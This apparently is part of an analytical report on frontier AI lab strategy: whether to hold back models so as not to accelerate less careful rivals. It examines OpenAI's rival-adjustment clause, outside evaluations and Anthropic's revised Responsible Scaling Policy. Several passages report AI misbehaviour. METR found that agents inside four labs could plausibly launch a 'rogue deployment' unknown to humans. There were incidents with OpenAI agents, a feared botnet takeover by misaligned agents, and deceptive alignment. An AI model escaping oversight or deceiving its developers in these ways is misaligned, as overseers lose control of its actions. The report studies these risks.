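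### Readiness to hold a model back

Good safety tests don't help much if a lab releases models that fail them. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI linking a breach of a safety threshold to a release decision. OpenAI's leaders could overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that voluntary safety measures were eroding before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

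Decisions about particular models are better evidence than pledges, but they can be hard to interpret. In August Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2, a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. It also told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. Its staff were using Model 2 heavily, so withholding it from customers didn't reduce the risks of internal use. OpenAI's Astra model is stronger evidence of restraint, because OpenAI intended to release it and slowed the release when it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities.

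### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, allows it to "adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI set four conditions when it announced the clause in April 2025. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

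The clause probably still stands. When OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework says OpenAI will continue to use and evolve the older policy. This is good evidence that the policy survives, but weaker evidence that the clause does, because OpenAI could have revised it.

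For some kinds of misuse, the clause makes sense. Someone who wants help with a weapon will probably use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting useful help from OpenAI's guarded model and a 60% chance with a rival's unguarded one. If OpenAI relaxes its filters until the 5% rises to 30%, the attacker will still prefer the rival's model, so OpenAI could honestly conclude that the change had not raised the overall risk by much.

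But that conclusion leaves out how the rival came to have its model. If OpenAI's own releases had brought the unguarded model forward by three months, OpenAI would have helped raise the attacker's chances from 5% to 60% that much sooner. It could then cite the rival's release as a reason to relax its own standards, and other labs with similar rules could do the same. The promise to remain more protective limits how far each lab can go, but the minimum still falls whenever the least careful developer takes less care.

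OpenAI could break this loop by refusing to use the clause when its own actions had sped up the rival, but it would be hard to establish how fast the rival would have moved otherwise. A simpler remedy would be to limit the clause to misuse that the rival's model already makes possible. The clause would then exclude loss of control, since a rival's carelessness doesn't make it any less dangerous for OpenAI to lose control of its own model, and a second lab running that risk adds to the total danger.

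It would also help to report the total risk alongside the risk that one company's models add, as Mowshowitz notes Anthropic does. The added risk can look small at every step while the total keeps rising.

### Self-assessment and outside evaluation

A lab has an interest in finding its competitors' safeguards worse than its own. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz describes conversations with Anthropic staff who expected to muddle through because they thought they were better at running things than other labs. These are one writer's anecdotes, but the contractor lapses and the misconfigured tests were failures at running things. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and wrote that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough".

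In a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, Amodei defended Anthropic's record by listing safety measures that had cost the company money, including its support for state AI laws, its strict biological filters and the delay of Mythos (reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). These costs are evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but they don't show how much risk the measures removed, or whether a rival removed as much for less money.

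Outside evaluators could settle much of this if they had similar access to every lab and could publish what they found. So far their terms have varied:

- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's own internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review, though it removed nothing.
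- For its November review of automated research at Anthropic, METR saw extensive private data and could disclose whether the company had redacted anything.
- Rein and Kaufman gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, can request an outside review of a Risk Report. It had not requested one for the August report.

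AI companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors, according to The Straits Times. By the reasoning of premise 1, this is a safety worry as well as a commercial one, because an evaluator who learns how one lab trains its models could speed up another lab. OpenAI reduced the risk by having Rein and Kaufman work on its premises, on devices that never left the building. Labs could also test one another's models. Felstead argues that joint testing would help catch blind spots unique to one lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic piloted it in 2025.

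These evaluations require the developer's consent, and a developer with weak safeguards has little reason to give it. Outsiders can download an open-weight model and test it without permission, but they can't see how its developer protects unreleased models or monitors its own agents. Evaluation is therefore more likely to settle the comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI, whose grades are already close, than comparisons with the developers for whom premise 3 seems most plausible.

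### If every lab falls short

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* looked at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together and considered whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any human knowing. METR thought the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), this was true at all four companies, although the models were still too bad at key steps to do meaningful damage.

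Suppose every lab's safeguards prevent the same share of the harm, and this share is too small. Premise 3 is then false, but *h*, the expected harm from each month of acceleration, doesn't have to be zero. It depends on how much harm gets past the rival's safeguards, not on whether another lab's are better. If a system would do 100 units of harm without safeguards and every lab prevents half of it, a rival's system still does 50 units, so bringing that system forward could still be a mistake.

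Premise 3 gives a lab a reason to treat its rivals' progress differently from its own. Without it, Anthropic would struggle to justify refusing to help OpenAI build a stronger model while building one itself. Anthropic could reply that two dangerous systems are worse than one, but OpenAI could make the same argument against Anthropic's system. If the two companies' safeguards are equally inadequate, the concern about pace applies to both.

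Anthropic worried that other developers might lack "commensurate safeguards". This could mean safeguards as good as Anthropic's own, or safeguards in proportion to the danger, a standard Anthropic could also fail to meet.

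## Whether faster progress by others adds to the risk

Premise 4 is that expected harm rises when a careless rival's system arrives sooner. This is true only if people would have been better prepared for a later arrival.

Preparing for more capable AI takes time. Researchers have to see how a model fails before they can fix it, testers need time with a finished model, and companies can't rebuild their security quickly. Lawmakers are slower still, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes politics as moving far more slowly than AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when developers hurry, researchers spend less time with systems at each level of capability, so they can expect to have made less safety progress when the next level arrives.

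The risk from faster progress depends on how long a dangerous system exists without adequate protection. Fast progress alone doesn't prove that protection is falling behind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that existing restrictions may already cover a new model's behaviour, or that its developer may hold it back until better controls are ready.

### The unprotected period

Suppose adequate protections against a dangerous kind of system will be ready in month 24, and a lab's act would speed up a rival by eight months. The table shows the effect for three possible rivals, using invented numbers.

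| Rival's arrival without the act | Arrival with the act | Unprotected months without the act | Unprotected months with the act | Months added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 30 | Month 22 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Month 20 | Month 12 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Month 40 | Month 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In general, if protections are ready in month *P* and the rival would arrive in month *R*, an acceleration of *a* months adds

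max(0, P − R + a) − max(0, P − R)

unprotected months. The acceleration is eight months in every row, but the added danger ranges from nothing to the full eight months. It is largest for the rival that would have arrived too early anyway.

The table assumes that the rival uses the protections once they exist. If it ignores them, its system is unprotected from the day it arrives until something else ends the danger, such as a law that forces the rival to comply. If that law takes effect in month 60, the rival due in month 40 would be unprotected for 20 months without the act and 28 with it. The act would then add eight unprotected months for each of the three rivals, including the one for which it added none in the table.

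Some protections work without the rival's cooperation. If companies have fixed the software flaws that a hacking model could exploit, it matters less whether the model's developer is careful. It is harder to think of an outside defence that would work if a developer lost control of a very capable model.

If the monthly chance of catastrophe is 1%, eight extra months of danger carry a risk of about 7.7%. But if the danger never ended, a catastrophe would almost certainly happen eventually, and speeding up a rival would make it happen sooner without making it much more likely.

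### How much protection a month buys

Protections usually improve gradually instead of arriving in a single month. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this with a stock of safety knowledge, *S*, and two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, whatever the speed. The total danger at any moment is

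(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

Slower progress adds months of exposure to risks that build up over time (state hazard) but does not change the total risk from the advances in capability themselves (step hazard). Delay therefore lowers the overall risk only if researchers learn enough in the extra time to make later models safer.

With the values in Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a year of safety research at a lab's usual level of effort adds 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard of every later model to about 36% of what it would have been. By the same formula, a developer that reaches each level eight months sooner, with eight months' less safety knowledge, faces about twice the hazard at that level. Gan assumes that a follower learns half as fast as the leader, which would make the hazard only about 41% higher. If developers learned nothing from the research, reaching a level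 sooner would not change the hazard.

Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan fitted the figure to judgments by the AI Futures Project, and the conclusions are sensitive to it. In Gan's scenario, the final model is about 57 times as dangerous as a risk limit of roughly 1% a month allows. Closing that gap would take at least 17.2 months, even if a lab devoted all its computing power to safety research. If the research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, longer than the scenario's entire 30-month development period.

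### Amodei's case for slowing down now

Amodei argues that extra time is worth more now than it was a few years ago. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody had a good answer for how they would use the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Trying to address their alignment risks seemed to him like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

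In September he wrote that developers could greatly reduce the risk by spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other uses he saw for that time, including better-run operations, more testing, and more interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. He feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

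The recent incidents support his claim that there is now something to study, but they don't show how quickly researchers can turn findings into protection. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If protections in the earlier example weren't ready until month 100, all three rivals would arrive before them, and each would add the full eight months.

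Amodei argues for slowing the frontier, while premise 4 concerns a rival that may be some way behind it. Researchers can study the leading labs' models however fast that rival moves, but slowing the rival gives researchers more time to turn what they learn into protections before its system arrives.

### Would the rival have arrived anyway?

*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, which Paul Christiano published in January 2023, makes several objections to premise 4. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Christiano had worked on it at OpenAI, where Amodei was once his manager. Critics said the technique had made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous capabilities closer.

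Christiano replied in part that others would have developed RLHF anyway as it became commercially important. In a footnote he added much later, he made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over about three years. That might have brought powerful AI a few days closer.

Christiano's critics thought ChatGPT showed a larger effect, because OpenAI had trained it with RLHF and its success had drawn money into AI. In the comments, Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. One critic estimated eight to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new investment to aim more directly at powerful AI. Both estimates were guesses, but they illustrate how the replaceability objection can reduce the estimated acceleration without removing the harm.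 The harm disappears only if the rival would have arrived on the same date anyway, and in that case premise 1 is already false.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one person argued that Christiano's contribution must have been neutral if others would have done the same work. The reply was that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most science and engineering. The same reasoning applies to rivals. All three rivals in the example would have arrived anyway, but the act left two of them unprotected for longer.

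Asking only whether each lab is replaceable can also hide the labs' joint effect. Suppose three labs are about to publish the same method on the same day. If any one of them held back, a rival would still learn the method from the other two. No single lab makes a difference by publishing, even though together they give the rival the method.

Gan's model of a leader and a follower gives a sense of how much a follower might depend on the leader. In simplified form,

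follower's monthly progress = its own research + 0.106 × its distance behind the leader

The follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculated the 81% from them, so these figures are illustrative rather than measured. Like the earlier distillation estimate, they cover the whole frontier, not one lab's release.

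Withholding help can't hold a rival back forever. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would match the leader's performance in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects that a pause could slow this progress, while AI help with research could speed it up. Withholding help is therefore most useful if adequate protections are a few years away, because if they are decades away, it can shorten the unprotected period but not prevent it.

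### Overhang

Christiano also worried that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, unused potential that allows a sudden catch-up later. People would underestimate AI for longer, then progress would come faster and more abruptly once they noticed their mistake. He preferred that the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because low spending leaves more room for a rapid increase. He expected these effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing down.

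In the more common version of the worry, chips keep improving during a pause, so labs can train much larger models as soon as it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities and places the truth somewhere between them. Labs might return to the path they would have followed without the pause, which would make the delay temporary. Or progress might resume at its old rate, so that a 12-month pause makes everything afterwards 12 months late.

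In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months and research speed grows with its square root. After a year's pause, a lab therefore has four times the computing power and does research twice as fast at the same level of capability. If the leader and the follower both pause for two years, the time the follower would need to reach the point where the leader paused falls from 12 months to 5.7.

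Evidence from other technologies is thin. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for examples of overhang and found none. But few technologies have stopped for years while an essential input kept improving as quickly as computing hardware does, so this doesn't rule out an overhang in AI. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 as a reason for OpenAI to move fast, then rushed to build far more computing hardware. This casts doubt on whether that was his real reason, but the argument could still be right.

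*Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that an overhang makes a pause less helpful from the claim that it makes the pause harmful. If a rival loses eight months and later makes up six, it still arrives two months later than it would have. For the delay to do harm, the rival would have to get further ahead than it would have been without the delay, or pass through dangerous capability levels so quickly that researchers learned less from them. A single lab that withholds a method also creates less of an overhang than a general pause would, because the rival keeps training models and using its new chips.

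How much of a delay lasts depends on what the lab holds back. According to Lifland's modelling, a lab that postpones pretraining by six weeks while continuing its research delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days before each new model can be used for AI research, applied throughout AI's rapid rise, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. This delay grows because slower research also postpones the tools for later research. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that withholding a research tool from a rival that has no good substitute could have a lasting effect.

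### When a month matters most

Even if a rival makes up lost time later, those later months may be the most valuable for safety work. Christiano expected most of the effective safety work to happen once people had systems much closer to posing a risk. Such systems could show, for example, deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. He thought bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week was not a major harm, partly because so little work to reduce the risk was going on in 2018.

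This suggests hurrying through the early stages and saving the delay for the end. Bostrom's recent paper on timing similarly recommends, in many cases, moving quickly to AGI (roughly human-level AI) and then pausing briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). For the scenario, Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month rise at full speed.

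There are reasons to think the early months have some value. *If Anyone Builds It* stresses that some steps in alignment work can't begin until others are finished. Adding researchers later therefore can't fully replace time lost at the start. Gan points out that later research may be more productive but waiting leaves earlier models less protected.

Speeding up early progress also helps only if someone slows down later. Suppose a rival would spend ten months on fairly safe models and six on dangerous ones before building something catastrophic. If another lab's actions cut the first stage to six months, the second still takes six. Researchers get no more time with dangerous models, and lawmakers have four fewer months overall. The risk could fall if the rival used those four months to make its dangerous models safer, but a developer with weak safeguards is unlikely to do that.

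This argument was a fair reason to worry less about acceleration in 2018, but it is now a reason to worry more if Amodei is right that today's models are already worth studying for their dangers.

### Learning from exposure

People may also prepare sooner if they see dangerous systems sooner. Suppose a rival's early arrival alarms companies and governments enough to bring protections forward by *b* months. If the rival would have arrived before the protections anyway, speeding it up then adds *a* − *b* unprotected months. For the rival due in month 20, it adds none only if protections also come eight months sooner. Two months would be enough for the rival due in month 30.

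Companies can respond to warnings within weeks. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks after a series of incidents with its agents, before releasing the model to a limited group. In September, OpenAI's largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold while the company added new guardrails. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division also supported Amodei's call to slow down.

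Governments were less willing to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. A warning can therefore improve a company's precautions without leading to a law that binds its rivals.

The incident that Amodei cites also came from a leading lab. People will probably learn less from a follower that builds a similar system months later, because they have already seen what such a system can do. They would learn more if the follower's system revealed a new danger, such as one that arises when anyone can download a model that strong. Even then, exposure helps only if the first serious failure is small enough to recover from.

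### The cost of delay

If advanced AI would save lives, delaying it also means that more people die. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if we consider only people alive today. In a note on the paper, he adds that deciding what is best overall would require considering other important factors.

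Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, explains that whether a delay is worthwhile depends mainly on how quickly the risk falls during it. Suppose that safe superintelligence would end ordinary deaths. A year's delay is then worthwhile for people alive today if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than their chance of dying that year. Bostrom puts that chance at 2.5%. Carlsmith puts it at 0.75%, based on about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. The delay could lower the risk by much less and still improve humanity's chance of survival, because Carlsmith uses a non-AI extinction risk of about 0.1% a year.

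For an eight-month delay, these rates give the following thresholds.

| What the delay puts at risk | Yearly risk | Reduction in AI risk needed over eight months |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today, Bostrom's figure | 2.5% | 1.67 percentage points |
| People alive today, Carlsmith's figure | 0.75% | 0.5 percentage points |
| Humanity's survival, Carlsmith's figure | 0.1% | 0.07 percentage points |

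In the three-lab race model discussed earlier, a one-month delay by all three labs cut the risk of catastrophe by about two percentage points, which is above every threshold. But that model starts from a 75% risk. If the risk is much lower, or safety research makes slow progress, the lives lost to delay could outweigh its benefit. Carlsmith expects at least a few years of delay to be worthwhile under ideal coordination. He also warns that delay does more harm if the world becomes more dangerous in the meantime, for instance because weaker AI makes biological weapons easier to build.

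These calculations apply to delaying superintelligence for everyone. Slowing one follower does much less harm if patients and researchers can still use the leading lab's models. The harm is greater if the follower serves people whom the leader doesn't, or if its competition makes useful models cheaper. A lab should count those losses in *G*, along with any benefit it would have to withhold from its own customers to slow the follower.

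## Holding back alone, leading by example, or binding everyone

The good that a lab counts in *G* can include the effects of its whole strategy, as well as what one model does for its users. Anthropic claims that its strategy makes AI safer, because a careful company at the frontier changes how other companies behave. If so, that benefit may justify some acceleration of rivals, and testing premise 5 means judging the strategy as well as each release.

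A lab that worries about its rivals could hold back regardless of what they do, stay in front and try to get them to copy its precautions, or press for rules that bind every developer. Anthropic has drawn on all three ideas since its founding in 2021.

### What Anthropic said about the frontier

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic said that it left most of its capabilities research unpublished and had held back the first Claude. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards. Many people believe that Anthropic once promised not to push the frontier forward, but none of these public statements is a promise to stay behind other labs.

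The stronger version rests on recollections of private conversations. According to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern reportedly came away with the same impression. In a discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one reader recalled an employee saying the company wanted to be near the front but not at it, to avoid accelerating the race. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* is critical of the company but acknowledges that this was "not a hard public commitment".

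People who knew Anthropic in those years disagree about how widely its staff shared this aim. Their accounts are similar enough to make it likely that some staff did, but they don't establish that the company broke a promise in 2024 when it announced that Claude 3 set new industry benchmarks.

Anthropic's attitude to leading has changed. In 2023 it said it released Claude because the gap with public systems had narrowed. By 2026 Amodei was arguing that being in front had benefits.

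### Whether Anthropic sped up the field

Part of the critics' case concerns work Anthropic's founders did before they started the company. In 2019 several of them developed scaling laws, which describe how predictably a model improves with more computing power and data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. This work gave other labs a reason to spend far more on training, but it would have done so even if they had never founded Anthropic.

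The case against Anthropic is that it added a strong competitor. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI published nine criticisms of the company, which Mowshowitz summarizes. They included a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. His reply is a fair answer to a charge of hypocrisy but not to the charge of acceleration, because ordinary business can also speed up a race.

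Nobody has measured how much faster the field moved because Anthropic joined it. In the three-lab model discussed earlier, adding a third competitor raised the pace far more than slightly changing one lab's speed. If real labs behave similarly, Anthropic's largest effect came from entering the race, and holding back now would undo only part of that effect. The size of the effect also depends on what the founders would have done instead. If they had stayed at OpenAI, there would have been one fewer competitor but a stronger OpenAI.

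### How the race to the top works

Amodei's "race to the top" means showing that a precaution is practical, then using something like market pressure to spread it. He denies that it means building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and detailed public reports on risk help outsiders judge the whole industry.

Amodei gives the most detail about hiring. Many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

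Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice because they think the company wants to hear it, leading competitors to overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Candidates can also cite only practices they know about, so hiring pressure should spread a published safety policy more easily than better protection for model weights, which outsiders can hardly see.

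The mechanism probably has the least effect on the developers that matter most to premise 3. OpenAI and Google compete with Anthropic for many of the same researchers and customers, but DeepSeek and Alibaba, which received some of the lowest grades for safety, mostly don't.

#### How much leading adds

In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company practising it is at the frontier, a lesson he said he had learned repeatedly. In November he put it more mildly in a footnote, saying that the strategy still works from behind but not "quite as powerfully". Calvin had also criticized Anthropic for commenting that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled that better.

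The difference between these statements matters because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, only the extra influence from leading can justify the extra acceleration. Suppose that rivals' systems will be in use for ten months before adequate protections exist, and that 50% of the possible harm gets past the rivals' own safeguards. If Anthropic's example reduces this share to 40%, but its lead brings the systems forward by *a* months, the two effects cancel when

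(10 + a) × 0.40 = 10 × 0.50

which gives a = 2.5. The strategy lowers the total harm if it speeds rivals up by less than two and a half months.

Suppose that Anthropic could reduce the share to 42% from second place while speeding rivals up by only one month. The harm would be 11 × 0.42 = 4.62, compared with 5 if Anthropic had no effect. Taking the lead would reduce the harm further only if it sped rivals up by less than 4.62/0.40 − 10 = 1.55 months in total, or about 0.55 months more than staying in second place. These numbers are invented, but they show how a strategy can reduce harm overall while its most competitive part increases it.

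### What rivals copied

Safety frameworks are the clearest example of a practice that spread. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

The 11 companies had other influences besides Anthropic. METR was promoting the idea in 2023, and the British government asked leading companies to outline such policies before its AI safety summit that November. Some of the 11 would probably have published a framework anyway. Having a framework also doesn't make a company careful, as xAI's and Meta's poor grades show.

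Anthropic (2026) gives two more examples in its own review of the strategy. Some companies began using classifiers similar to Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons, and governments in California, New York and the European Union started to require frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. If Anthropic's example helped produce these laws, it may have influenced companies that would never have copied it voluntarily.

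The most precisely dated case is from September 2026, when Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. *‘We must slow the pace’* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Altman called this "a great idea" the same day and wrote that OpenAI would do the same. Altman also said OpenAI had been discussing for weeks how to pace frontier development, so Anthropic may have sped up OpenAI's promise more than it caused it. Mowshowitz thinks neither company has fully kept its promise, because full access would expose trade secrets.

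Rivals seem less eager to copy precautions that lose customers. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said competitors sometimes use this strictness as a selling point against Anthropic. When they do, market pressure works against the safeguard.

It is harder to tell whether rivals copied Anthropic's speed. Mowshowitz believes they did, but he doesn't estimate by how much. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker, but that doesn't show that Anthropic is the reason Google is moving fast. Google had been in a hurry since ChatGPT came out, when Anthropic had no public product.

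Safety practices leave evidence, such as a published policy or a new filter, and outsiders can see who adopted them first, but there is no comparable evidence of how much a lab has sped up its rivals. A lab that judges its strategy by listing the practices others copied will therefore tend to overestimate the strategy's net benefit, even if the list is accurate.

### The 2026 change to the Responsible Scaling Policy

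Anthropic's best-known promise to hold back was in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". Most readers took this to mean Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

The promise always had an exception. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The broader second version, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

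Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24 and removed the general promise to pause. It separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The existing protections against chemical and biological weapons stayed in the first group, while security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing model weights moved to the second.

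Anthropic's reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. It said that if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Firstpost, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

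If Anthropic stopped, the fastest remaining developers would set the pace, and they aren't the least careful ones, which weakens the argument about the weakest protections. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be in front, and both had grades close to Anthropic's. The world would lose the difference between Anthropic's safeguards and theirs, which is much smaller than the difference between Anthropic's and DeepSeek's. A better reason not to pause is that Anthropic would lose influence and access to the newest models for research. Anthropic would also have to subtract the acceleration its own progress causes from the benefits of continuing.

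#### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, defended the new version in a post giving his own views. He thought the company could no longer keep its old promises without stopping. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next danger thresholds within two years, and he thought protecting model weights from state-backed thieves by then would require a pause, possibly for years, or restrictions that slowed the company just as much.

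Karnofsky also expected a pause to alarm few people, because of a "grey zone" in which a lab can no longer show that a model is safe but may be far from able to show that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models added little biological risk. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky feared that governments and competitors would see a pause on such evidence as crying wolf.

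Another objection was that the old policy made it harder to be honest about risk. Finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could force Anthropic to stop, so the company was under great pressure to find that the model hadn't. Karnofsky had felt this pressure, though he didn't think it had led to unreasonable decisions. The new Risk Reports don't trigger a pause automatically, which should make it easier to report bad news.

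Anthropic's policy describes the race as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if everyone slowed down. Karnofsky doesn't think it is mainly a coordination problem. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma because some companies just behind the frontier would treat another's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". But players in a prisoner's dilemma would take that opportunity too, so the two views differ on whether those companies would prefer a general slowdown to a general race. If they would, they might accept a shared rule; otherwise, someone would have to impose it.

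Karnofsky didn't rule out a unilateral pause, in different circumstances, to sound the alarm. But he predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like the old one. By November both OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily delayed some training. These delays don't refute him, because they lasted only weeks and didn't follow from such a policy. They do show that a company can pause briefly and stay at the frontier.

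#### The critics' case

Williams and Freund, who began with a rather negative view of the change, argue that the old promise made releasing a dangerous model more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. They add that a pause might have convinced outsiders that the danger was serious, whereas a report disclosing a high risk and justifying the decision to go ahead probably won't. They also worried that companies that had copied Anthropic's framework would now copy its retreat without adding the new reports, which would reverse the race to the top.

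They also argued that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic reasoned, the company should have been pushing harder for regulation. But on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep, and they noted that it hadn't lowered any existing safeguard.

Some commitments to hold back survive, but they depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic says it will do |
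|---|---|
| It clearly leads with a "highly capable" model | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that the risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

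A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams in fields that affect international security.

The table leaves out the case in which Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one competitor is careless. The argument about rivals is mostly about this case, which is likely when the American labs are so evenly matched. The second commitment also wouldn't make labs more careful by itself, because if every lab promised to be careful once all the others were, they could all remain careless without breaking the promise.

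### Rules for everyone

A shared limit would remove much of the conflict between safety and influence. If every lab had to slow down, Anthropic could do so without falling behind the others, and its progress would put less pressure on them.

Amodei proposed three steps towards this in September. First, each frontier company would admit independent evaluators, much as government supervisors work alongside staff at some banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily while governments worked on legislation, according to The Indian Express.

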